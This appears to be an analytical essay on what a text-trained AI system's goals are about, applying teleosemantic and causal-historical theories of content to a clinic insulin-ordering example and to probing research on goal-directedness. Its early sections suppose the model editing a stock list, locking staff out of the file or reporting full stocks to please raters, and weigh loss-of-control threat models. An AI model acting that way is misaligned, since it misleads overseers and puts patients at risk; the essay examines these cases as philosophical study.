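# What a text-trained AI system's goals are about: teleosemantic and causal-historical accounts

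## What it means for a goal to be about something

Beliefs, desires and sentences are about things: a belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The content of a mental state or sentence is what it is about, what it represents as true, or what would fulfill it. Philosophers have long disagreed over what gives a state its content, and they developed most of their theories for people and animals. The same problem arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from human writing. It concerns goals as well as beliefs. If such a model works steadily toward an outcome, something must determine which outcome that is.

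Suppose a small clinic hands its ordering to a language model trained only on text. The model reads stock lists, delivery notes and staff messages, and writes orders to a wholesaler. Its goal is to keep the clinic stocked with insulin. In one version, the clinic puts this goal in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. In the other, the developers trained the model on ordering until it behaved this way without instruction.

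The most obvious candidate for what the goal is about is insulin, the hormone in the vials in the clinic's refrigerator. The model's training included records but no vials, however, so the goal may instead be about records, and require a stock list on which the insulin line never falls to zero. Or it may be about approval, since people judged the model's work and their verdicts shaped it. On an ordinary day all three goals are met, because the vials are there, the list shows them and the manager is pleased. Suppose the refrigerator then fails overnight and the insulin spoils, while the list still shows forty vials, and a nurse mentions the failure in a message. If the goal is about insulin, the model needs to place an urgent order. If it is about records, the model needs to do nothing. If it is about approval, the model needs to do whatever the judges would approve of, and if they look only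 at the list, that may be to report that stocks are full.

### The argument from missing contact

Some writers hold that a system without contact with the physical world cannot have goals about physical things, and that it is less dangerous for that reason. None of those discussed below sets the argument out in exactly these steps, but it comes to this:

1. An AI system can escape human control, in the way the gravest warnings describe, only by pursuing goals about physical things: people, machines, its own hardware.
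2. A system can have goals about physical things only if it has had contact with physical things, and reading about them is not contact.
3. A text-trained system, meaning one whose only contact with the world runs through human-written text and training signals, has only read about them.
4. So a text-trained system cannot escape human control in that way.

This section examines premise 2, the premise about content. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives premise 1 some support. It gathers the threat models in the literature and finds that agency, including the pursuit of goals, is integral to all of them. But this does not show that the goals must be about physical things. A model whose goal is for a list to read "forty vials" can achieve it by editing the list and, if the staff keep correcting the entry, by locking them out of the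 file. So even if premise 2 is true, more is needed to show that text-trained systems are "less dangerous".

The writer Venkatesh Rao comes closest to stating the content premise outright. His *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, written when GPT-3 was current, claims that the scraped text and images of the internet are not "about anything, the way an infant's visual field is about the world". In his view, a system trained on them could have at best a dream-like experience, and special fears of a superintelligent version made no more sense than fear of ghosts. Rao is asking whether there is anything it is like to be the system, and he answers no because he thinks the data are not about anything. His claim about the data doesn't depend on his argument about consciousness, but it looks shaky. A delivery note for forty vials seems to be about forty vials, and Rao himself describes the internet's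 text as strings that people produced about the world. His complaint must then be either that the collected text is incoherent or, more seriously, that what the writers meant does not pass to a machine trained on their words.

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* gives a milder version, calling an AI system's understanding of the physical world "limited and secondhand". Secondhand knowledge of insulin is still knowledge of insulin, so accepting this description means accepting most of what the content premise denies.

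In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, argued that to do deliberate harm, an entity must break its goal into subgoals and know that it has finished one before it moves to the next. That requires knowing what has become true in the world, and Saba held that a language model cannot decide what is true. This argument concerns whether a system can find out that its goal has been met, which is separate from what the goal is about. A clinic manager on a long flight cannot find out whether a delivery came, but her wish for it to come is still about the delivery. Saba was also writing about "passive" models of the GPT-4 period. A model that places an order and then reads the receipt has evidence that the step is complete, much as the manager would.

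Other objections that often accompany these concern power. Noahpinion (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, argued that language models have no route to catastrophe because they only talk, and only when somebody prompts them. Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, answered this kind of objection by saying that humans are an excellent alternative for an AI without robots, which can use them through social manipulation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats a body as one channel of influence beside software, networks, organisations and human operators, but cautions that the published experiments on tool use do not establish unrestricted autonomy. Even if these replies succeed, they do not affect the content premise, since a system could have a goal about insulin without being able to move any, and another could move a great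 deal of insulin in pursuit of a goal that is only about text.

Still others doubt that language models have goals at all, and the content premise matters only if they do. TechCentral.ie's column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, published after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, denies that a language model can decide to wipe out humanity, on the grounds that it has no mind and no model of the world. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests more cautiously that real agency in an engineered system may require learning by interacting with the physical world, and that this alone may not give the system an objective of its own.

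### Terms

Reference is the relation between a word or state and the particular thing or kind it picks out, as the word "insulin" picks out the hormone. Content is broader and covers whole claims and demands. The line "insulin: 40 vials" on the stock list has descriptive content, which presents things as being a certain way, and is false if the refrigerator holds thirty. The order "send forty vials" has directive content. It cannot be false, but it is unsatisfied if the wholesaler sends nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* draws the same contrast for minds by saying that we assess beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or not. A goal state is a state with directive content that steers behaviour toward an outcome, so it is satisfied or not, as desires and orders are. Asking what the clinic model's goal is about therefore means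 asking what would satisfy it.

The vehicle of a content is the physical or computational item that carries it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives sound waves and marks on paper as the vehicles of speech and writing, and arrangements of neurones as the vehicles of thought. In a language model, the vehicle might be a string in the prompt, a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a pattern of activation (the numbers that arise as the model processes a text). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, programs built around a language model, which store their beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences in files. Anyone can find these vehicles by opening the files, but no one can tell from a vehicle alone what gives it its content, just as no one can tell from the chemistry of the ink whom a letter is about.

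A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The representation is aimed at the paper, but its content is *cat*. Every theory of content must allow for such errors. If a state were about whatever caused it, the paper would be part of what the cat representation is about, and nobody could ever be wrong. A theory of goals must likewise allow for failure, which would be impossible if a goal were about whatever it brings about.

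Misrepresentation also helps to tell candidate contents apart, because what a state is about determines which cases count as errors. Suppose the clinic model has an internal state that normally activates when insulin is low, and a typing error in the list sets it off. The state is mistaken if it is about insulin, but correct if it is about the list.

### How a text-trained system comes about

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares this with the token that did come next and shifts each weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. After "people with type 1 diabetes need daily injections of", the weights move so that "insulin" gets a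 higher probability. The quantity that the program lowers is the average, over the whole body of text, of

−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens),

which is small when the model gives high probability to what the human writer in fact wrote.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Feedback training addresses this by having people compare the model's answers and mark which they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, includes helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy among the norms involved. People may rate the clinic model's orders without ever looking inside a refrigerator.

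In outcome-checked training, a program decides whether the model's output earns reward. For example, a test suite runs the model's code, or a proof checker checks each line of its proof, and the output earns reward if it passes. A developer could train the clinic model this way in a simulated clinic, where software counts the simulated vials at the end of each month.

The training consists entirely of strings and scores. Insulin affects it only through people who have dealt with insulin and written about it, or who have used their knowledge of it to make a judgement or design a test.

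### The symbol grounding problem and the octopus

The sentence in the clinic's prompt is about insulin because English speakers understand it that way. Papineau shows that interpretation cannot explain all content. Speakers understand the sentence by having certain thoughts, and those thoughts need content too. If they got it from being interpreted by further thoughts, the explanation would never end, so some states must have content in their own right. The prompt's meaning can therefore come from its readers, but whether anything inside the model has meaning in its own right is a separate question.

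In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this question about the AI of his day and called it the symbol grounding problem. Classical programs manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes, and Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything to the program itself. He compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses, and the demand for contact in premise 2 descends from that proposal. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that the same worry applies to language models, which process vectors, or long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. One can still ask whether a vector in a model trained on text is ever about dogs or uranium.

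The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known statement of the doubt for language models in a 2020 story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. But when A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out, the octopus can do little more than congratulate her. When a bear attacks and A asks what she can make from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus learned the form of the language without the meaning, and that A had been supplying the meaning of its replies.

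*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls the view that text-only models fail Harnad's test the most commonly accepted one, though it lists philosophers who disagree. The bear episode in the octopus story is about competence, and on that point the story is now less convincing. The octopus has overheard only one pair of correspondents, whereas a language model has read many accounts of bears, sticks and emergencies, and its advice may be quite good. But the doubt about content does not depend on the octopus failing, because an octopus that answered every message perfectly might still have states that were only about pulses on a cable.

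Häggström recommends asking whether any argument against language models would also count against humans. This one partly does, because many people who order insulin could not tell it from water and know it through labels and what others tell them. The parallel is incomplete, since these people have senses and have handled many other things, but it shows that contact with insulin itself cannot be the requirement. Defenders of the content premise need to say what contact is needed, how much of it is enough, and why writing by people who had that contact does not transmit it.

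### Two kinds of theory

In causal-historical theories, the best known of which is Saul Kripke's account of names, a chain of use fixes what a word refers to. Somebody names a thing or a kind, others pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker, still referring to the original thing or kind. Speakers can refer to something without knowing much about it. A clerk who believes that insulin is a kind of sugar still orders insulin when he writes "insulin" on an order form, and his belief is false because it is about insulin. On this view, distance from the thing is much less of an obstacle, since most users of most names are far down the chain. The view applies most naturally to the prompted version of the clinic case, where there is a word to trace. Whether a machine that learned the word from text joins the chain is open to dispute, and where training alone produced the goal, there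 may be no word to trace.

Teleosemantics bases content on function, usually the effects for which selection favoured a state or the systems that make and use it. In Papineau's example, vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third, and these responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. The response fixes the content, so the eagle call means *eagle* even if clouds and aeroplanes often set it off. In general, if a system responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and the system exists to achieve an end *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* under which *B* achieves *E*. A desire's own end is the most immediate result that it is supposed to produce. The function of the desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has fulfilled that function even if the stomach then fails. By that standard, the clinic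 model's goal is about insulin if training kept the goal state because it got insulin onto the shelf, and about the list if training kept it because of its effect on the list. This account suits the trained version of the case better than the prompted one, in which the goal is minutes old and has no history of selection.

The two accounts can be combined, and Coelho Mollo and Millière answer Harnad's problem by requiring both a causal link and a history of selection. They also say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that has no mind, understands nothing and is not conscious. Critics dispute this. In a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causal connections change nothing in principle. He may well be right about understanding, but the content premise concerns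 what a goal is about, and the argument it supports requires nothing more.

Goals create a difficulty for any account that ties content to causes. The Encyclopedia traces to Roderick Chisholm the argument that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because both ends of a physical relation must exist and people can think about unicorns, which do not. Next month's delivery does not exist yet either, and it never will if the goal fails. The usual reply is that such contents are built from parts that do refer, in this case the clinic, insulin and a date. The Encyclopedia warns that this strategy has notorious difficulties, but some version of it seems unavoidable for goals, because they nearly always concern things that have not happened yet.

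Few of the leading systems of 2026 are trained only on text. Most also learn from images and act through tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines language with images, body position and sequences of movement. These additional inputs do not automatically settle whether a system's goals can be about things in the world. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) argues that even models that process images and video do not truly engage with their environment, and a photograph of a vial is a record of it, as a written description is. The text-only system is best understood as the limiting case, since it has the least contact with the world. If its goal can be about insulin, then missing senses do not prevent other systems from having such goals either. If its goal cannot be about insulin, it is still an open question whether the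 goal of a system with a camera in the refrigerator can be.

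## Finding the state that carries the goal

Causal-historical theories explain an item's content by the chain of use behind a particular word, and teleosemantics explains it by the history of selection behind a particular trait. To apply either theory to the clinic model, we first have to say which item we mean. The model has at least four candidates, and they have different histories.

### Four candidate vehicles

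In the prompted version, the clinic's sentence, "Keep the clinic stocked with insulin," guides no action until a model reads it and acts on it. It is the obvious candidate for the state that carries the goal, because anyone can read it and the history of the word "insulin" can be traced. But if the clinic pasted it into the prompt of a model too weak to order anything, there would be no goal state, even though the sentence would still be about insulin, just as it would be on a note taped to the refrigerator.

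A second candidate is the activation pattern that arises when the model reads the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the hypothesis that activations refer to things in the world. They compare activations to occurrent beliefs, which a person is using at the moment, and weights to dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps while thinking of something else. If the comparison extends to goals, an activation pattern is something like an active desire. It affects the orders directly, and researchers can test this by altering the pattern and seeing what the model writes. But the pattern lasts no longer than the session, so selection cannot have favoured it, only the machinery that builds such patterns.

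In the trained version, no one wrote a sentence stating the goal. The state that lasts from one session to the next is a disposition in the weights to turn stock lists and messages into orders. This disposition went through training, so a theory based on selection could apply to it. But it is hard to isolate, because the weights that produce insulin orders also produce everything else the model writes, and perhaps no separate part of them stands for insulin.

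Finally, the goal may belong to the whole loop of model, prompt, memory files and tools. Suppose the clinic replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the files, and the ordering continues as before. The goal survived the change if it belonged to the loop, but not if it was in the old model's weights. The loop is also more closely connected to insulin than the weights were, since it includes the wholesaler's replies and the staff's corrections, although these all arrive as text.

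Several of these may carry goals at once, and the goals may conflict. A clinic could take a model trained to keep insulin in stock and instruct it to cut spending.

### The form of a goal and its content

Two vehicles can differ completely in form and still carry the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the linguistic distinction between syntax and semantics to make this precise. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect more of a numerical reward. They treat the reward as syntax, because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, whereas researchers often treat it as the goal. If *u* is a utility function and *a* is positive, then *u′* = *au* + *b* assigns different numbers to outcomes but yields exactly the same preferences. In their view, both functions therefore mean the same preference over policies, where a policy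 is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

The form also limits what a goal can mean. Abel and Ho report a proof that some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones match no reward function of the standard kind, which scores each step without regard to earlier ones. Suppose the clinic orders from wholesaler A or B on Mondays and Thursdays, and accepts all policies that use the same wholesaler on both days and no others. A–A outscores A–B only if ordering from A on Thursday earns more than ordering from B, but B–B outscores B–A only if it earns less. No assignment of rewards can meet both conditions, although the clinic's wish is simple to state in English.

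This semantics does not settle whether a goal is about insulin. In a simulated clinic where the list always matches what is in the refrigerator, a goal about the list and a goal about the vials favour the same policies, so they count as one goal. For agents that observe only part of their environment, one line of work that Abel and Ho describe goes further, explaining what an agent wants in terms of its stream of observations. On that view, all of a text-trained model's goals would be about text, because it observes only text. But this conclusion follows from a choice of formalism, and someone who thinks the goal is about insulin can reasonably choose another.

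Their distinction between goals and habits is more useful here. A goal combines with new knowledge to change behaviour, and a habit may not. In a classic kind of experiment, researchers move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops running to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal. We could test the clinic model in a similar way. Suppose its usual wholesaler stops selling insulin and a staff message names another firm. If the model writes to the new firm, it seems to have a goal. If it keeps sending orders to the old one, training has probably given it only a habit, in which case there is no goal state whose content needs explaining.

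### Three accounts of directive content

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, illustrates the contrast between directive and descriptive content with a shopping list. The list is directive when it guides what a shopper buys, and only descriptive when someone writes it to record what is in the bag. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a summary of her theory, explains directive content in terms of a producer, which makes the directive representation, and a consumer, which uses it. The producer has the function of guiding the consumer's action, and the consumer has the function of making the world match the content. So a directive representation calls for *p* when its consumer has the function of bringing about *p* when guided by it.

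In the prompted version, the clinic manager is the producer and the model is the consumer. If training gave the model the function of carrying out instructions, the manager's sentence calls for whatever carrying it out would involve. In the trained version, the producer is the model's earlier layers, which build an activation pattern, and the consumer is its later layers, which use the pattern to choose tokens. The immediate effect of the later layers is text. Whether the pattern calls for insulin or only for an order depends on which of the later layers' effects is their function.

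Millikan adds that some representations are descriptive and directive at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and regards them as more primitive than a combination of separate descriptive and directive representations. The trained model may have only representations of this kind. For example, a single state might activate when insulin stock runs low and trigger an order, with a content like "insulin is low, get more". A search for a separate goal state would then find none, even though this state has directive content.

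For Papineau, a desire is itself a consumer of beliefs. It uses them to select actions, and its content is the specific effect it has the function of producing. Since functions here come from selection, a desire for *p* is a state that exists because its predecessors, guided by beliefs, brought about *p*. Such a state does not have to take the form of a sentence, so a disposition in the weights could qualify.

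But a disposition to act need not involve a desire. Papineau sees no good reason to credit frogs with desires, because a frog uses separate systems to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, each with its own channel of information. It has no central system in which shared beliefs serve different desires. The clinic model looks different, since it can use one stock list to write an order, answer a nurse's question or draft a budget. But its ordering might still use a separate channel of information. One sign of this would be if the model, told of the broken refrigerator, answered questions about it correctly but then placed orders as if the refrigerator still worked.

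The clinic model's goal may be about more than making an order appear, even though that is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A thirsty person's desire also works through arm movements, but Papineau does not treat those movements as its content. The movements vary, but they all get water into the body. By the same reasoning, if one state leads the model to place orders, chase late deliveries and ask a neighbouring clinic for spare vials, insulin is a good candidate for its content. If the state only ever produces the same order form, text is the better candidate.

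According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Fred Dretske held that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. A desire for *R* is a state that makes *R* reinforcing. While an animal is in that state, getting *R* strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Thirst makes water reinforcing, so a thirsty rat that gets water by pressing a lever will press it more often. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a complete theory, in which to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. The entry notes a strange consequence, that a creature unable by nature to move or feel could still have desires. This is an advantage when applying the theory to a language model, because people commonly deny that models have desires on the grounds that they cannot move or feel.

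### Frozen weights and Dretske's account

Feedback training and outcome-checked training resemble reward-based learning in making high-scoring orders more likely, but the score comes from a reward model or a counting program outside the clinic model. The rat's own thirst determines what is reinforcing, whereas nothing in the clinic model does this. If the developers had rewarded empty refrigerators, the same procedure would have strengthened the opposite behaviour. On a strict reading of Dretske, then, the model had no desires even during training. A better candidate for having them is the larger system of model, scorer and training program, which used a representation of success, such as a count of simulated vials, to drive learning.

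Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and then nothing that happens at the clinic reinforces anything in them. A sleeping rat can still want water, in the sense of a standing readiness, because its own reward system will be there when it wakes. The model's reward is chosen by its developers, who may choose a different one if they resume training. A model that rated its own answers for training would come closer to having its own standard of success. That is not far-fetched, since Goldstein and Levinstein note that AI systems as well as people can supply the ratings.

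A model with frozen weights can still learn from its prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument, based on Grace Helton's work, that something that cannot revise its beliefs in light of evidence has no beliefs. They answer that language models do revise, because examples and corrections in a prompt improve their later answers in the same session. It is harder to make the same point about desires. If the clinic model reads that one wholesaler's delivery failed and another's arrived, it may use the second for the rest of the session. This could be reinforcement, but it looks more like drawing a conclusion from evidence.

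The case is stronger when the loop has a memory. *AI Wellbeing* describes Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. When Voyager makes a new item, it saves the instructions in a library and can reuse them as a single step. GPT-4's weights do not change, but success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. On Dretske's account, the loop may therefore have desires that the frozen model inside it lacks.

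The account's conclusion about the model alone is also a reason to doubt the account. By the same reasoning, a woman who can no longer learn from reward after an injury has no desire to drink, even if she still gets up and pours a glass of water when she is thirsty. That is hard to believe. Millikan's and Papineau's accounts avoid the problem because they make functions depend on the past. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if selection is not acting on hearts today. Likewise, if training gave the clinic model's goal state a function, freezing the weights does not remove it.

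### Looking for a goal inside a model

These accounts explain what would give a goal state its content, but finding such a state partly requires experiments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids drawn in text. They prompted the model to reach a goal square, one move at a time, and showed it the whole grid. They generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from completely open to maze-like, and ran ten attempts on each.

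The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, two vehicles influenced the model's moves and sometimes favored different ones.

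The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs for reading information from a model's activations. One probe predicted what each cell of the grid contained. On 11 × 11 grids, it was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best, while a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The better probe found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. When limited to a single cell, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

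Arghal and colleagues treated the decoded map as the model's belief about the grid and checked whether its moves made sense on that map. On average, 82.5% of them were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a poor map. But the real grid accounted for the moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probe missed some of the information the model used. The researchers used another probe to predict the next ten moves together. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% by guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing.

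This is good evidence that the model represents where the goal square is and something about the route. But this map is descriptive, since a model told to avoid the goal square would need the same one. The predicted moves are closer to directive content, but they are means, and a goal stays fixed while the means change. No probe was used to find a state that stays fixed in this way. Since the prompt contained the task, the goal may have been carried only by the words of the prompt and whatever activations they caused at each move.

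It is also unclear whether the decoded information affected behaviour. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model another grid. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of tokens the probes had read, had no effect, and the researchers leave the causal question open.

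A more direct search would keep the grid fixed, change the instruction from reaching the square to avoiding it, and look for activations that reverse the behaviour when replaced. Finding them would identify a state that carries the goal, but would not settle whether the goal is about a place in a grid or a letter in a text.

### Whether language agents have desires

Philosophers can argue that an AI system has desires even if they haven't found a state that carries its goals. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents have desires according to most standard theories of desire. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like.

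According to dispositionalists, to desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if one's beliefs were true. The agent acted in such ways. Interpretationists attribute desires where this explains behaviour well, and the agent's many conversations have little in common apart from the party. Representationalists require an inner item with the content *p* and the right causal powers, and a sentence about the party in the agent's memory file is such an item. But if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, agents without consciousness have no desires. Psychofunctionalists, who define desire by its role in the scientific theory of human cognition, may also deny that such agents have desires.

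The argument is persuasive about whether these agents have desires, but it helps less with what the desires are about. Like the clinic's prompt, the sentence in the memory file gets its meaning from its readers, so the representationalist's answer relies on content that came from outside the agent. The dispositionalist judges by results, and on an ordinary day the clinic model's orders satisfy a goal about insulin, records or approval equally well.

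Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, although Simon Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But they point out that users set these agents' goals and that nothing carries over between sessions. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces only shallow tendencies, which may amount to a patchwork of competing dispositions. The first two points seem weak, since an employee can come to want a report finished because her manager asked for it, and a desire can last as little as ten minutes.

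The patchwork is more troubling. It is related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can greatly change how a language model behaves. If the clinic model ordered insulin when a message called stock "low" but not when one called it "nearly gone", we could hardly credit the model with the goal of keeping insulin in stock. The grid experiments offer limited reassurance, because Arghal and colleagues rotated the grids but did not test rewordings of the instruction.

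Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies, which lead to different answers about content. The first is that each session creates a separate agent. An instance playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, even if another instance wrote a poem the day before. The clinic model's goal would then last for one session, its vehicle would be the prompt or the activations, and the search for its content would naturally start with the word "insulin". The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the changes. That goal would be in the weights, and it would be about approval even when the prompt mentions only insulin. The first reply explains more simply why a model can pursue quite different tasks well in different sessions. To support the second, someone would have to show that the model keeps trying to please its users when doing so conflicts with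 the task they set.

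## Tracing a goal's words back to things through human text

If the clinic model's goal starts with the manager's sentence, then what the goal is about depends at least partly on what "insulin" refers to. When the manager types the word, it refers to the hormone. Philosophers disagree about whether it still refers to the hormone when the model writes "send forty vials of insulin" to the wholesaler. According to causal-historical theories, the answer depends on where the model's word came from.

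### Names, chains and experts

In the lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone by a name passed down through a chain of speakers, even without knowing enough to pick that person out. He was attacking an older view, which he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever best fits the description the speaker associates with it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, quotes Kripke's example of a man who has heard about the physicist Richard Feynman in a marketplace. The man knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, and he can't remember who mentioned him. He still refers to Feynman when he says "Feynman", because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that began with Feynman's parents.

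On Kripke's account, as Koch sets it out, whoever introduces a name can give it to a thing that is present or stipulate that it will stand for whatever satisfies a certain description. Someone who hears the name joins the chain only if she intends to use it as the person she heard it from did. Kripke's example is a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark. He learned the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but he uses it to refer to the aardvark.

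Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of stuff. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell his best-known thought experiment. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people on each planet have been talking about. Putnam also stressed deference to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", what she says is false. Her word refers to beeches because she uses it for whatever the experts call beeches.

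### From the pancreas to the order form

In 1909 the Belgian physician Jean de Meyer proposed the name "insuline", from the Latin for island, for a substance he thought the islets of Langerhans in the pancreas secreted. Nobody had isolated it, so he was naming it by description. In Toronto in 1921 and 1922, Frederick Banting, Charles Best, James Collip and John Macleod prepared pancreatic extracts that lowered blood sugar. They first called the active substance "isletin" and then settled on "insulin". Because they had extracts containing it, they were closer to naming a sample. The word therefore has at least two origins, which happen to lead to the same hormone. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a single act of naming is an idealisation and that real words often have messier origins.

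Doctors, manufacturers and patients then learned the word from one another, and many of them used it in journal articles, package leaflets and forum posts. Developers gathered copies of these texts into a training corpus, and the model learned from them during pretraining where to expect the word. When the clinic model writes an order, it produces the tokens for "insulin" and another program turns them into letters. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the Toronto group had kept the name "isletin", the model would probably write "isletin" in its orders.

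The prompt adds a second, much shorter route. The manager learned the word from other people and typed it, and the model repeats it in an order. Koch notes that a chatbot could in principle inherit a name's reference from a user's message in this way, but only within that conversation, since developers of most current models do not feed prompts back into training. The phrase "the clinic" needs this route because nothing in the corpus determines which clinic it refers to. That depends on who wrote the prompt and which clinic she had in mind.

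Converting text to tokens need not break the longer chain, even though tokens are not always words or meaningful parts of words, as Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The program that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has almost no history of use. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, have a good answer to this kind of worry. A photocopier responds to ink, and nothing in its workings corresponds to a word, but a photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. Reference depends on whether the process as a whole reliably turns words into words.

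### Luke, the ants and the language model

The disputed link runs from human writers to the model. Mandelkern and Linzen approach it with the example of Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke believes the article and texts the claim to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, which he could not do unless "Peano" in his message referred to Peano. So Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is false and he could not tell Peano from Gödel.

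In a variation on another of Putnam's examples, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells out the same sentence. A passer-by could interpret the trail, but the ants have not said anything about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because his word has a history that leads back to Peano. They say the difference cannot be knowledge of Peano or experience with him, because Luke has almost none.

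Suppose that a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. A sceptic will object that the model had access only to the forms of words, which do not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the training texts are forms "with particular histories of referential use". Those histories can determine what the model's words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Luke's word referred even though he had no access to its history either, and wrongly believed that it led back to the discoverer of the incompleteness proof.

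They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the outside. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. He is in effect a text-trained person, so his case is a problem for anyone who holds that a thinker can never come to refer to things by reading alone. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably means something by what he types. A sceptic can accept that Izzy refers and say that his intentions distinguish him from a text-trained AI system.

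Mandelkern and Linzen claim only to have undermined one argument, the argument from form, and say they have no decisive case that models' words refer. Whether a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model's use of it traces back to him in the right way, and their evidence that it does is that models use language in apparently ordinary ways. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words. If they are right, the word in the clinic's order can refer to insulin, but that doesn't settle whether the model's own goal is about insulin.

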